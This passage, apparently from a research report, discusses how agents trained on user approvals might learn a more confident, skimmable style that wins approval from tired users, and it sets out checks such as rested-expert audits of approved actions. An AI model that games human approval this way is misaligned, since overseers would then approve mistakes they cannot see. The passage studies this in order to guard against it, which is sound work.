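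Few of these measures deal directly with training data. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should train on approvals only if they check them against an independent measure of review quality. They also propose testing whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as users tire, an idea they present as new and inspired by sycophancy research. Leaving out almost instant approvals would be a simpler precaution, but it would also discard many correct approvals of obviously safe actions. Asking rested experts to judge a random sample of approved actions would cost more, but it would show how often users had wrongly approved an action and whether smooth summaries had made those mistakes more likely.
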